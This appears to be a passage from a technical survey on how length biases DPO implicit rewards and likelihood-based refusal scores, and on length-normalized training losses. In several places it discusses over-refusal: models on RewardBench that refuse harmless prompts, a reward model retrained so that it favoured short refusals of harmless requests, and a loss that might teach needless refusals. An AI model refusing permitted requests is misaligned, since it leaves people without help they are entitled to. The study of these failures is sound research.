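The expected implicit reward for a source's texts is positive if training moved the model closer to the way the source writes, and negative if it moved the model away. Either effect tends to grow with length. Preference data often uses answers sampled from the reference model. No model can be closer to these samples than the reference model itself, so their expected implicit reward is never above zero and tends to fall as they get longer. The same trained model can therefore give longer texts higher rewards among its own samples and lower rewards among the reference model's. Lamparth and colleagues cite an argument by Lu and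 colleagues (2024) that the sum grows with length. This is true on average for the trained model's own samples, but not for every text.

The reward for an answer can be divided among its tokens in more than one way, so a token's log-ratio doesn't necessarily measure how good that token is. Lamparth and colleagues explain that one can add to each token's reward a value that depends on the text before the token, and subtract the corresponding value for the text including it. Over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave only a term that depends on the prompt. If a researcher scores only the first 20 tokens of each answer, the value at the cut remains. It depends on the answer's text up to that point, so it doesn't cancel when two answers are compared.

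### A refusal against 300 tokens of style

Take a 15-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer to the same prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$. Safety training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 0.4 nats per token. It also shifts the model's general style, perhaps towards numbered steps and complete sentences, and the harmful answer happens to be written that way. Its tokens gain 0.03 nats each. The implicit rewards are

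$$\hat r_{\text{refusal}} = 0.1 \times 15 \times 0.4 = 0.6, \qquad \hat r_{\text{harmful}} = 0.1 \times 300 \times 0.03 = 0.9.$$

The reward margin is −0.3, so the pair counts as an error under reward accuracy. The gain per token is 13 times larger for the refusal, but the harmful answer has 20 times as many tokens. If the same answer had stopped at 200 tokens, the two rewards would have been equal, and at 150 tokens the refusal would have had the higher reward. Changing $\beta$ when scoring the two finished models would not correct the error, because it multiplies both rewards by the same number.

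The style change could just as easily have made the harmful answer less likely. If each of its tokens had lost 0.03 nats, its reward would have been −0.9 and the margin +1.5, and the model would have looked much safer than the refusal's reward alone would suggest. Summing over tokens magnifies per-token changes more in the longer text, so the direction of the error depends on how training changed the model's style.

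These amounts are large compared with the effects of real changes in behaviour. The reward margin equals $\beta$ times the change in the log-likelihood margin between the two models. Raising a model's refusal rate from 10% to 90%, a rise of 4.4 nats in the log-odds, contributes 0.44 to the reward margin. The style change in the example contributes about twice as much, 0.9, in the opposite direction.

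A distant reference model makes the problem worse. Preference training alone may change each token's probability only slightly, but comparing a finished assistant with its base model also counts everything the model learned about how assistants write. The typical drop in branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured after alignment tuning amounts to 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token on the models' own text. Even if a fixed answer gained only a tenth of the smaller figure, or 0.07 nats per token, it would gain 14 nats over 200 tokens, which is 1.4 in implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

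### How strongly implicit rewards correlate with length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) made the first measurements in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH data and on TL;DR, a set of human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts. On average, the preferred answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH and about 8% longer in TL;DR. They then regressed the implicit reward on answer length, once for answers in the preference data and once for answers sampled from the trained models.

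Length had little or no correlation with the implicit reward on the preference data. On the models' own samples, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward for models trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which is a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68. The models in this comparison differed in how heavily the training objective penalized length. The pattern appeared in all of them, although a strong penalty made the correlation on the preference data negative.

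Lamparth and colleagues return to these results in an appendix of published evidence. They report that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance on the models' own samples in 11 of the 12 settings with a length penalty. They ran no new experiments for this and give no figure for the twelfth setting. The 12 settings seem to be the combinations of two datasets, three values of $\beta$ and two penalty strengths. The 19% to 37% range is lower than the original one, but the two are compatible because the new range covers more values of $\beta$ and leaves out the unpenalized models.

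Park and colleagues concluded that the implicit reward becomes biased towards length when it scores answers unlike those in its training data. That is plausible, since DPO's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets. However, some of the correlation would appear even if unfamiliar answers caused no bias. On a model's own samples, the expected running total cannot fall as tokens are added, so longer answers will tend to have higher implicit rewards if training has changed the model's wording at all. The sampled answers also reached lengths that were rare in the preference data, and length usually explains more of the variance in reward when lengths range more widely, even if each extra token adds the same amount.

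Park and colleagues used 256 held-out prompts, apparently with one sampled answer to each. If so, the regression compares rewards across prompts, where the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel. Some prompts need longer answers than others, and if that term also varies with the kind of prompt, it could strengthen or weaken the correlation between reward and length. Testing whether the longer of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher reward would require several answers per prompt. The figures are good evidence that implicit reward and length are correlated in a model's own output, but they don't show how much of the correlation comes from a learned preference for length.

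The same paper shows that implicit reward depends on more than length. The average implicit reward on a model's own samples is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, so measuring one also measures the other. Some models trained with a length penalty and a small $\beta$ gave answers of the same average length as unpenalized models trained with $\beta = 0.5$, yet had moved significantly further from the reference model, so they must have changed more per token. In another comparison, on HH, the penalized model's answers were roughly half as long as the standard model's, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Halving the length at an unchanged rate per token would have halved the divergence, so length could account for most, but not all, of the difference.

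Separately trained reward models, called explicit reward models, also have length biases. Lamparth and colleagues tested five of them on prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and found an average absolute correlation of 0.32 between reward and length before any correction. The penalized DPO models' 19% to 37% corresponds to correlations of about 0.44 to 0.61. The implicit rewards look more dependent on length, but the models and prompts were too different for a fair comparison.

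### Scoring refusals on RewardBench

In 2024, researchers began to use implicit rewards to rank public models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. A model scores a point if it gives the chosen answer the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%. For explicit reward models, the benchmark uses the number the model outputs. For DPO models, it compares the two answers' summed log-ratios against the reference model, without dividing by length. Both answers share a prompt, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels.

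The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the chosen answer is a refusal. Of these, 100 have requests for dangerous content, 100 have requests for offensive content, and the rest use prompts from two existing safety sets, XSTest (154) and Do-Not-Answer (136). The other 250 pairs, also from XSTest, have harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the chosen answer helps. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of four models trained with DPO ranked correctly.

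| Model | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, should refuse | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 |

Lambert and colleagues read the Qwen scores as a sign that the model is likely to refuse harmless requests, and they attribute the Zephyr scores to training for helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Length could produce similar scores. If the refusal were the shorter answer in every pair, a rule that always picked the shorter answer would get all 490 pairs where refusing is correct right and the other 250 wrong, and score 66% overall. A rule that always picked the longer answer would do the reverse and score 34%, with a profile like a more extreme Zephyr.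 A researcher who sees only these accuracies can't tell an overcautious model from one whose training happened to lower the probability of long texts.

Harmless prompts at least expose a scorer that relies on length alone. Tülu 2 ranked more than 80% of the pairs correctly on three of the four refusal subsets and on the harmless prompts. Neither length rule could do this if refusals were always shorter. Training data also matters. Two other Zephyr models differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data for DPO. The version trained before the developers removed refusals from the data scored 74.3% on safety, and the version trained afterwards scored 61.0%. A scorer can have a profile like Zephyr's without summing over tokens. UltraRM-13b, an explicit reward model, ranked only 18% of the dangerous pairs correctly but 94.8% of the harmless ones.

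The effects of length and refusal can also be hard to separate in explicit reward models. Lamparth and colleagues describe a reward model whose accuracy on one safety subset of another benchmark, RM-Bench, fell by 44 percentage points after researchers changed the weights of the preference pairs and retrained it. The researchers traced the drop to pairs in which people preferred a long helpful answer to a short refusal. The new weights reduced the influence of these pairs, and the model shifted towards short refusals of harmless requests.

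RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, and the headline accuracy of its successor, RewardBench 2, is also measured on one. Park and colleagues found the strong correlation with length on the models' own samples, and only a weak one on existing preference data. A DPO model could therefore do well on either benchmark and still give its own long answers inflated rewards.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

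RewardBench also suggests that implicit rewards carry over less well to new kinds of text. Lambert and colleagues tested the models on older preference collections, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and human-ranked summaries. Tülu 2 70B scored 52.8% on these sets, StableLM 2 12B 48.4%, and three Qwen1.5 chat models between 41% and 43%, which is worse than guessing. The best explicit reward models scored between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models had an advantage because they had trained on other parts of the same collections, but Starling-RM-34B had not and still scored 71.4%.

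Using a larger model did not close the gap. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 scored 83.9% on safety, up from 73.3% for the 7-billion version, but only 52.8% on the older collections, up from 47.7%. Implicit rewards sometimes scored higher, though. On deliberately tricky chat questions, Qwen1.5 14B scored 70.2% and Starling-RM-34B 57.2%, while on ordinary chat questions Qwen scored only 57.3% and Starling 96.9%. Lambert and colleagues describe DPO models' performance as more variable, which fits these results better than calling them uniformly weaker.

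The sum over tokens is one possible reason. An explicit reward model typically has a final layer that converts its representation of the whole answer into a single score, and it learns directly which differences between answers should change that score. A DPO model's score on an unfamiliar summary depends on how training changed its prediction of every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with quality. RewardBench does not isolate this mechanism, because the models it compares differ in base model, training data and size, and its older collections mix several kinds of text. A cleaner test would train an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same starting point on the same pairs, then score both on new answers of matched length.

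## Which length corrections are used in scoring, and what does each assume?

Evaluators can correct a finished model's scores for length by dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its length, subtracting a baseline from it, or scoring only part of the answer. Each correction assumes something about how refusals and harmful answers differ apart from length. The two invented models help us test those assumptions because we know how often each one refuses. Model A refuses 10% of the time, always with the same 12-token sentence, and Model B refuses 90% of the time, in varied wording.

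### Dividing by the number of tokens

The most common correction is the mean log-probability per token. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$s_{\text{token}}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \log P(y \mid x).$$

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists the mean log-likelihood per token as one remedy for the bias of summed scores towards short options. Using the mean assumes that refusals and compliant answers are equally predictable per token, apart from the model's preference between them.

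The invented models don't meet this assumption. Model A's mean is −0.19 for the refusal and −0.50 for the compliant answer, so the score is still higher for refusal, even though the model complies nine times out of ten. Model B's mean is −1.21 for the refusal and −0.41 for the compliant answer, so the correction gives its margin the wrong sign, where the summed margin had the right one.

Some researchers exponentiate the mean token log-probability, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly a model favours a known answer. For Model A, the geometric mean is 0.83 for refusal and 0.61 for compliance, though A refuses only 10% of the time.

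To see what goes wrong, write $p$ for the probability that the model gives this kind of answer at all, and $h$ for the average cost of the wording per token. Then

$$s_{\text{token}}(y) = \frac{\log p}{n} - h.$$

The choice to refuse or comply contributes $\log p$ to the log-likelihood once, however long the answer is, so dividing by the number of tokens shrinks its effect. Raising Model B's compliance rate from 10% to 90% would change the log-likelihood of its 400-token answer by 2.2 nats, but the mean by only 0.005. The mean depends almost entirely on $h$, the predictability of the wording. Even if B complied with only one request in $10^{138}$, its token mean would still favour compliance.

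Taking the mean removes most of the direct effect of length. Model B's mean margin is −0.80 with 20-token refusals and −0.79 with 200-token ones, while its summed margin falls from +138 to −78. The mean is also more sensitive than the sum to how often A refuses. The mean margin would start to favour compliance if A refused fewer than about one request in 400, but the summed margin would do so only if A refused fewer than one in $10^{43}$.

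A softer version divides the sum by $n^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum and $\alpha = 1$ the mean. No single exponent gives the right sign for both models, because A needs $\alpha$ above 1.34 and B needs it below 0.64. Evaluators can also regress the scores on length and keep the part that length doesn't predict, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) does as a check. Some training losses, such as SimPO's, also use the token mean.

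### Why long answers get better averages

The token mean can also give long answers higher scores, because later tokens are usually easier to predict. For example, if each of the first 20 tokens in an answer has a log-probability of −1.2 nats and each later token has −0.4, the mean is −1.2 for a 20-token answer, −0.48 for a 200-token answer and −0.44 for a 400-token answer. The longer answers score higher because they contain a larger share of easy tokens, even though all three answers are equally predictable at any position they share.

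*LBR* (2026) describes this problem in recommender systems that rank items by the likelihood of their titles. Summed scores favoured short titles. Dividing by the length raised to a power $\alpha$ shifted the recommendations towards long titles, which often have a higher share of easy tokens. This division could lower accuracy even when $\alpha$ was close to zero.

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, on selecting training data rather than on safety. The researchers collected five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems from each of four reasoning models, 16,000 in all. They scored the solutions with another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and kept five per problem using each of four existing selection methods. One of these methods keeps the solutions with the highest token mean, on the theory that a model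 learns best from text to which it already assigns high probability.

The average log-probability rose steadily from the start of a solution to its end, and longer solutions had higher means. Yet the selected solutions were shorter, at about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reasoning steps, which are roughly sentences in their main analysis. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions. A longer step has more easily predicted tokens to offset that difficult start, so its mean is higher. In one example, an eight-token step that begins "But again" has a mean of −2.15, and a 67-token step with the same opening has a mean of −0.41. All four methods preferred solutions with long steps.

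One of the four source models wrote longer steps than the others, and its solutions had higher means at every overall length, but something else about its style could also have raised those means. Whatever the cause, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 59.4% on a mathematics test after training on the solutions with the highest means, compared with 73.2% after training on solutions picked at random. Leaving the first token of each step out of the mean when selecting solutions raised the score to 77.8%.

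The same dilution could affect a safety score. The token where an answer turns towards refusal or compliance is probably among the harder ones to predict. In Model A's answers, that token has a weight of 1/12 in the refusal's mean and 1/200 in the compliant answer's.

### Ranking without sampling

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) doubt that ranking accuracy computed from length-normalized likelihoods means much in practice, because nobody samples from these likelihoods and it is unclear how one would.

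A sampler that chose among all strings of up to 100 tokens, giving each a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, would produce gibberish of the maximum length almost every time. There are vastly more 100-token strings than shorter ones, nearly all of them are gibberish, and even gibberish has a geometric mean above zero.

A score can still rank answers without being a sampling distribution. People use a reward model's output to pick the better of two answers, and that output isn't a sampling distribution either. I think this argument is sound if the claim is only about sorting texts, since a researcher can check the ranking against human labels. But it doesn't support the further claim that a model with a higher normalized margin will refuse more often. Of the two invented models, Model A has the higher normalized margin and refuses far less often.

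Chen and colleagues tested four chat models on the AlpacaFarm preference data, using both summed scores and token means. Ranking accuracy was 40% to 42% with summed scores, which is worse than guessing, and 53% to 54% with token means. People usually prefer the longer answer, so length alone may have caused many of the errors with summed scores. But a mean that favours long answers would rank some of those pairs correctly just because the preferred answer is longer. The gain of 11 to 14 points therefore doesn't show that the models recognize better answers once length is controlled for.

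### Characters and bytes

The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so two models can get different means for the same refusal partly because they split it differently. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this:

$$s_{\text{char}}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{\text{number of characters in } y}.$$

Biderman and colleagues offer the byte version in their evaluation library. According to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, dividing by characters removes the length bias, but that holds only if both answers are equally predictable per character. If tokens have the same average length in refusals and compliant answers, dividing by characters leaves the sign of every token-mean margin unchanged, so it gives the wrong result for Models A and B too. B's refusals would score higher only if their tokens were about three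 times as long as those in its compliant answers.

The correction can also introduce a difference where there was none. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that "yes" and "no" are single tokens, but "yes" has one more character. If the leading space is counted, as OLMES requires, a model that gives "no" a probability of 54% and "yes" 46% would be scored as answering "yes".

Gu and colleagues compared four rules (no correction, dividing by tokens, dividing by characters, and subtracting a baseline) on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with 15 base models. For all 15 models, dividing by characters gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, and subtracting a baseline gave the highest on OpenBookQA. On all but one benchmark, dividing by tokens was the best rule for at most one model. These results can guide the choice of rule for a known benchmark. They provide little evidence about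 refusals, because a rule may give the highest accuracy on short factual options for reasons unrelated to length.

A length correction can't make up for scoring a model in a different format from the one it was trained on. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. It got 93.9% of HellaSwag questions right when it picked a letter, but only 68.3% when they scored the text of each option and divided the score by its length in characters.

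### Subtracting the likelihood without the prompt

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares an answer's log-likelihood after the prompt with its log-likelihood after a neutral prompt $x_0$, such as an empty string or the word "Answer:".

$$\text{PMI}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0).$$

The subtraction resembles the implicit reward, except that the baseline comes from the same model with a neutral prompt in place of the request, instead of from a reference model. It assumes that this baseline captures whatever makes an answer easy or hard to predict, apart from how well it fits the request. PMI suits options with unusual wording, such as "Whirlpool bath", and Gu and colleagues recommend it for three benchmarks where such options are common.

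With refusals the assumption fails, because PMI rewards answers that are specific to the prompt. If the neutral prompt gives each answer its average probability over all prompts, Bayes' rule turns the formula into

$$\text{PMI}(y) = \log P(x \mid y) - \log P(x),$$

which measures how much the answer reveals about the request. "I can't help with that" could follow thousands of different requests. A page of instructions for one task almost gives the request away.

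Suppose Models A and B each refuse a neutral prompt once in a thousand times, and the log-probability of each token of their instructions is 0.3 nats lower after the neutral prompt than after the request. Model A's refusal then has a PMI of 4.6, and its 200-token instructions have a PMI of 59.9. The margin of −55.3 has the right sign, since A usually complies. But B's refusal has a PMI of 6.8 and its 400-token instructions have a PMI of 117.7, for a margin of −110.9, so B appears to favour compliance even more strongly although it refuses 90% of the time. The score again depends on length, but now it favours the longer answer. Using a generic unsafe answer would reduce the problem.

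PMI doesn't reliably help on multiple-choice tests either. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested PMI and division by a power of the length on a model that answers questions about pictures of birds and dogs. Both corrections raised accuracy when the shorter option was correct and lowered it when the longer one was. For PMI, the average change ranged from a gain of 0.5 percentage points to a loss of 1.95. This is surprising because both corrections normally help longer options, so researchers need to check a correction on their own data.

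*Consistency Without Alignment* uses PMI as its main score and also computes the sum and the token mean. The rules often picked different options, with agreement rates of only 58.0% and 63.4%, even though no option was more than twice as long as another in the same item. PMI was chosen before the results were known, so the choice could not depend on which rule gave the most welcome answer.

### Cutting answers short

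Another approach scores only the first $k$ tokens of each answer:

$$M_k = \log P(y^{\text{safe}}_{1:k} \mid x) - \log P(y^{\text{unsafe}}_{1:k} \mid x).$$

Setting $k$ to the length of the shorter answer truncates both answers to equal length. Both sums then have the same number of terms, but the comparison still assumes that the two texts are equally predictable per token. Truncation can also remove the text that matters for safety. The first 12 tokens of a harmful answer may contain nothing harmful, and truncating an explanatory refusal may drop the referral to a helpline.

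With a very small $k$, the score relies on a different assumption, that the model's choice shows in its first few tokens. For the invented models,

$$M_k^A = -2.2 + 0.5k, \qquad M_k^B = 2.2 - 0.8k.$$

The constant is the true log-odds of refusal, and each further token adds a difference due to wording. Model A's margin has the right sign for up to four tokens and Model B's for up to two. Beyond that, the accumulated wording differences exceed the log-odds of refusal. Cutting the answers to equal length leaves 12 tokens for A and 20 for B, far too many for the margin to have the right sign. The table shows the corrections applied to the two models and to the earlier variation on each. Positive numbers favour refusal.

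| Model | True log-odds | Token mean | PMI | Equal length | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 | +0.31 | −55.3 | +3.8 | −1.7 |
| A, after training to refuse | +2.2 | +0.50 | −50.9 | +8.2 | +2.7 |
| B | +2.2 | −0.80 | −110.9 | −13.8 | +1.4 |
| B, with long refusals | +2.2 | −0.79 | −110.9 | −157.8 | +1.4 |

Only the first-token score has the right sign in every row, because the invented models make their choice at that token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* restricts its analysis of training to the first token, citing earlier evidence that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that refusal wording nearly always appears within the first five tokens.

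Some real answers don't follow this pattern. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* quotes a reply in which Mistral opens with "I'm here to help you" and then refuses to help someone find a buyer for stolen goods. Asked to help open a fake bank account, Llama first offers general information and declines only in the second half of the sentence. A score based on the first token or two could count both answers as compliant. It would also fail if an attacker wrote the opening, because the model would then refuse or comply only in later tokens.

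### Adding up refusal phrases

Instead of comparing two answers, a researcher can add up the probabilities of a list $S$ of refusal phrases:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x).$$

Adding up the probabilities of listed refusal phrases assumes that the list covers most refusals, matches few helpful answers and counts nothing twice. For Model A, a list containing its one refusal sentence gives the correct score, 0.10. For Model B, the list has to use short openings, because each complete refusal has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion and even a hundred of them would add up to almost nothing. If the listed openings covered 60% of B's refusals, the score would be 0.54, which is too low but still shows that B usually refuses.

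Openings can overlap, though. The list in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". Every answer that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one, so the sum counts the longer phrase's probability twice. Keeping only the shorter phrase would fix this. The paper used its list to track a small Qwen model through safety training, and found that the refusal probability for a harmless question about hurricanes rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages. Double counting might have inflated that figure, but the change over time is still informative if the overlap stayed roughly constant.

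An apology doesn't always introduce a refusal. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Qwen2.5 answers an English question about a secret mission with "I'm sorry", then says the question is confusing and asks for more details.

### Refusals in four African languages

That study shows how much the choice between a phrase total and a normalized score can matter. It translated questions from the Do-Not-Answer safety set into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Each question had a literal translation and a version adapted to local culture. The researchers considered judge models unreliable in these languages, so they scored refusal phrases in English and the target languages instead. One score was the phrase total. The other, which they call the normalized sequence log-likelihood (SLL), takes the phrase with the best token mean:

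$$\text{SLL}(x) = \max_{y \in S} \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of tokens in the phrase. The table gives both scores for the literal translations. A higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse.

| Language | SLL | Phrase total |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.280 | 0.18% |
| Hausa | −1.563 | 3.57% |
| Swahili | −1.742 | 0.22% |
| Twi | −2.512 | 0.23% |

Amharic has the highest SLL and the lowest phrase total. Cultural adaptation can also move the two scores in opposite directions. For Swahili, the adapted questions lowered the SLL by 0.015 but raised the phrase total from 0.22% to 0.24%, though both changes are tiny.

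The paper uses the SLL for its main comparison on the grounds that dividing by the number of tokens corrects for differences in tokenization, since tokenizers split Amharic into more pieces than English. But the division could itself make scores depend on tokenization. Suppose a tokenizer keeps a word whole and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The word's log-probability and its token mean are then both −1.6. If another tokenizer splits the word into four pieces, the first piece might have a probability of 0.2 and the other three nearly 1, because they only complete the word. The sum is still −1.6, since the model is no more likely to write the word, but the token mean improves to −0.4.

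This may be why Amharic ranks first on the SLL. If a single phrase accounted for both of a language's scores, it would have about five tokens in Amharic and about two in Hausa. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over many prompts and several models, and a few prompts with a high refusal probability can raise the average phrase total much more than the average SLL. The best-scoring phrase for an Amharic prompt could also be in English, in which case the splitting of Amharic words would not affect its score.

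Dividing by characters or bytes would make the scores depend on the writing system instead. Amharic script usually writes a whole syllable as one character, which takes three bytes in the standard encoding, while a basic Latin letter takes one. Amharic phrases would therefore tend to score worse per character than per byte, compared with phrases in Latin script.

Averaged over the four languages, the phrase total was 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for adapted ones. The paper concludes that the models fail to start a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases, but this counts only refusal phrases on the list. In one Swahili example, Llama declines to open a fake bank account with a sentence that begins "Sina uwezo" ("I am not able"), which a list built around apologies such as "Samahani" could miss. The models also often repeated themselves, produced corrupted script or switched languages,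 so a low score may partly reflect an inability to write in the language. Qwen2.5 answered one Twi question with an apology in French because it misidentified the question as Wolof. If the list had included French phrases, this error would have been counted as a refusal.

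## What happens when length normalization is built into training?

Putting a length correction into the training loss changes the model, unlike correcting a score during evaluation, because the optimizer raises whatever quantity the loss rewards. Researchers have proposed many such losses since 2023, mainly to stop preference training from making chat answers needlessly long. The preferred and rejected answers in the data usually used with these losses differ in length much less than a refusal and a page of instructions do. In UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 general chat pairs, the preferred answers average 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235, according to *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

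### Weights and a constant

Most of these losses change DPO by giving tokens different weights or by adding a constant to the margin. Let $\ell_t$ be a token's log-ratio between the model in training and the reference model. Then

$$m = \sum_t w_t^+ \ell_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^- \ell_t^- + c, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

DPO gives every token the weight $\beta$ and sets $c$ to zero. Each pair changes the model in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, which we call the pair's pull. The pull is close to 1 when $m$ is very negative, 0.5 when $m$ is zero, and close to 0 when $m$ is large, so a pair that already has a large margin barely changes the model.

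### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and used the token mean as the reward:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{n^+} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n^-} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma.$$

The pull stays above 0.5 until the preferred answer leads by the target $\gamma$. Token means are much smaller in magnitude than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues set it to 2.0 or 2.5, compared with 0.1 or less for DPO, and used values of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.6.

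Without a reference model, a summed loss could fail on refusals. Model A, the invented model that complies 90% of the time, has a summed margin of 97.8 nats in favour of its refusal. At $\beta = 0.1$ the pull would be about 0.00006, so training on the pair would barely change a model that needs to learn to refuse. SimPO uses the token-mean margin, which is only 0.31 for Model A. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, $m$ is −0.38 and the pull is 0.59.

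Meng and colleagues saw a similar problem in chat data when they removed the division by length. The model learned poorly from pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. For the other pairs, reducing the loss required a large increase in the probability of long texts, and the model ended up writing long, repetitive answers. They tested the effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 21.5% for a Mistral 7B model trained with the division, 11.9% without it, and 15.1% with standard DPO.

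LN-DPO, short for length-normalized DPO, keeps the reference model and divides each answer's log-ratio by its length:

$$m_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\beta}{n^+} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{n^-} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

*AlphaPO* (2025) credits another loss, ORPO, with introducing length normalization, and says that SimPO inspired its use in the Tülu models. However, *SimPO*'s comparison of losses includes RRHF, a 2023 method that already used the token mean.

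### Penalizing the difference in length

Park and colleagues instead subtract $\alpha$ from the reward for every token in an answer. If this penalty is carried through the derivation of the implicit reward, the loss gains a constant:

$$m_{\text{R-DPO}} = \hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-) + \alpha\,(n^+ - n^-).$$

The constant is meant to discourage length, even though it has a plus sign in front of it. When the preferred answer is longer, the constant is positive and makes the update smaller, so the model learns less from a label that length may partly explain. The model learns more when the preferred answer is shorter. Individual tokens have the same weights as in DPO.

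On safety data with short refusals, this could lead a model to refuse too often. For example, the data might contain a harmful prompt where a 15-token refusal is preferred to a 300-token harmful answer, and a harmless prompt where a 300-token helpful answer is preferred to a 15-token refusal. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the values Park and colleagues used, the constant is −2.85 for the harmful prompt and +2.85 for the harmless one. At the start of training their pulls are 0.945 and 0.055, so the model learns about 17 times as strongly from the pair that teaches it to refuse. This imbalance follows from the formula, but whether it causes needless refusals in practice would need testing.

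Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let training choose the constant. Their method can correct for any attribute that software can read from an answer. For length, $g$ is 1 if an answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner and 0 otherwise, and

$$m_{\text{BA}} = \hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-) + \theta\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

The parameter $\theta$ estimates how much the annotators favour long answers. It can be one number for all annotators or a separate number for each. In the experiments, it settled at about 0.8 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 8 billion. Unlike the effect of R-DPO's constant, the effect of $\theta$ doesn't keep growing as the difference in length grows.

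Ferrara and colleagues also proved that if all annotators favour long answers, it is impossible to tell from the preference labels whether long answers are better or the annotators share a bias, because both explanations predict the same choices. Someone has to decide how much of the preference counts as bias. In safety data where the refusal is always the shorter and preferred answer, the loss could not distinguish length from refusal. The parameter $\theta$ could then account for every label by itself, and the model might learn little about refusing.

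### Counting fewer tokens of the longer answer

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), Lu and colleagues argue that summed rewards grow with length and introduce SamPO. SamPO computes rewards from a random subset of tokens, using the same number from each answer. On average, its margin for a pair equals the LN-DPO margin with $\beta$ multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. Pairs of long answers therefore still get larger margins than pairs of short ones.

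POET keeps the first tokens of each answer instead of random ones. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut both answers to the length of the shorter one, $k = \min(n^+, n^-)$, and then apply an ordinary loss such as DPO's or SimPO's. They argue that the opening of an answer largely determines its quality, but that the many later tokens outweigh the opening in a standard reward.

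LD-DPO keeps the extra tokens and reduces their weight. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, replace an answer's log-likelihood with

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le k} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > k} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a value of 0 ignores everything after the shorter answer's length, as POET does. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, so they stopped just short of POET.

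### One pair under each loss

The earlier example of a 15-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer shows how these losses differ. Training had raised the log-probability of the refusal by 0.4 nats per token and that of the harmful answer by 0.03. The table uses $\beta = 2$ for SimPO and LN-DPO and $\beta = 0.1$ for the others, with $\alpha = 0.01$ for R-DPO and $\alpha = 0.5$ for LD-DPO.

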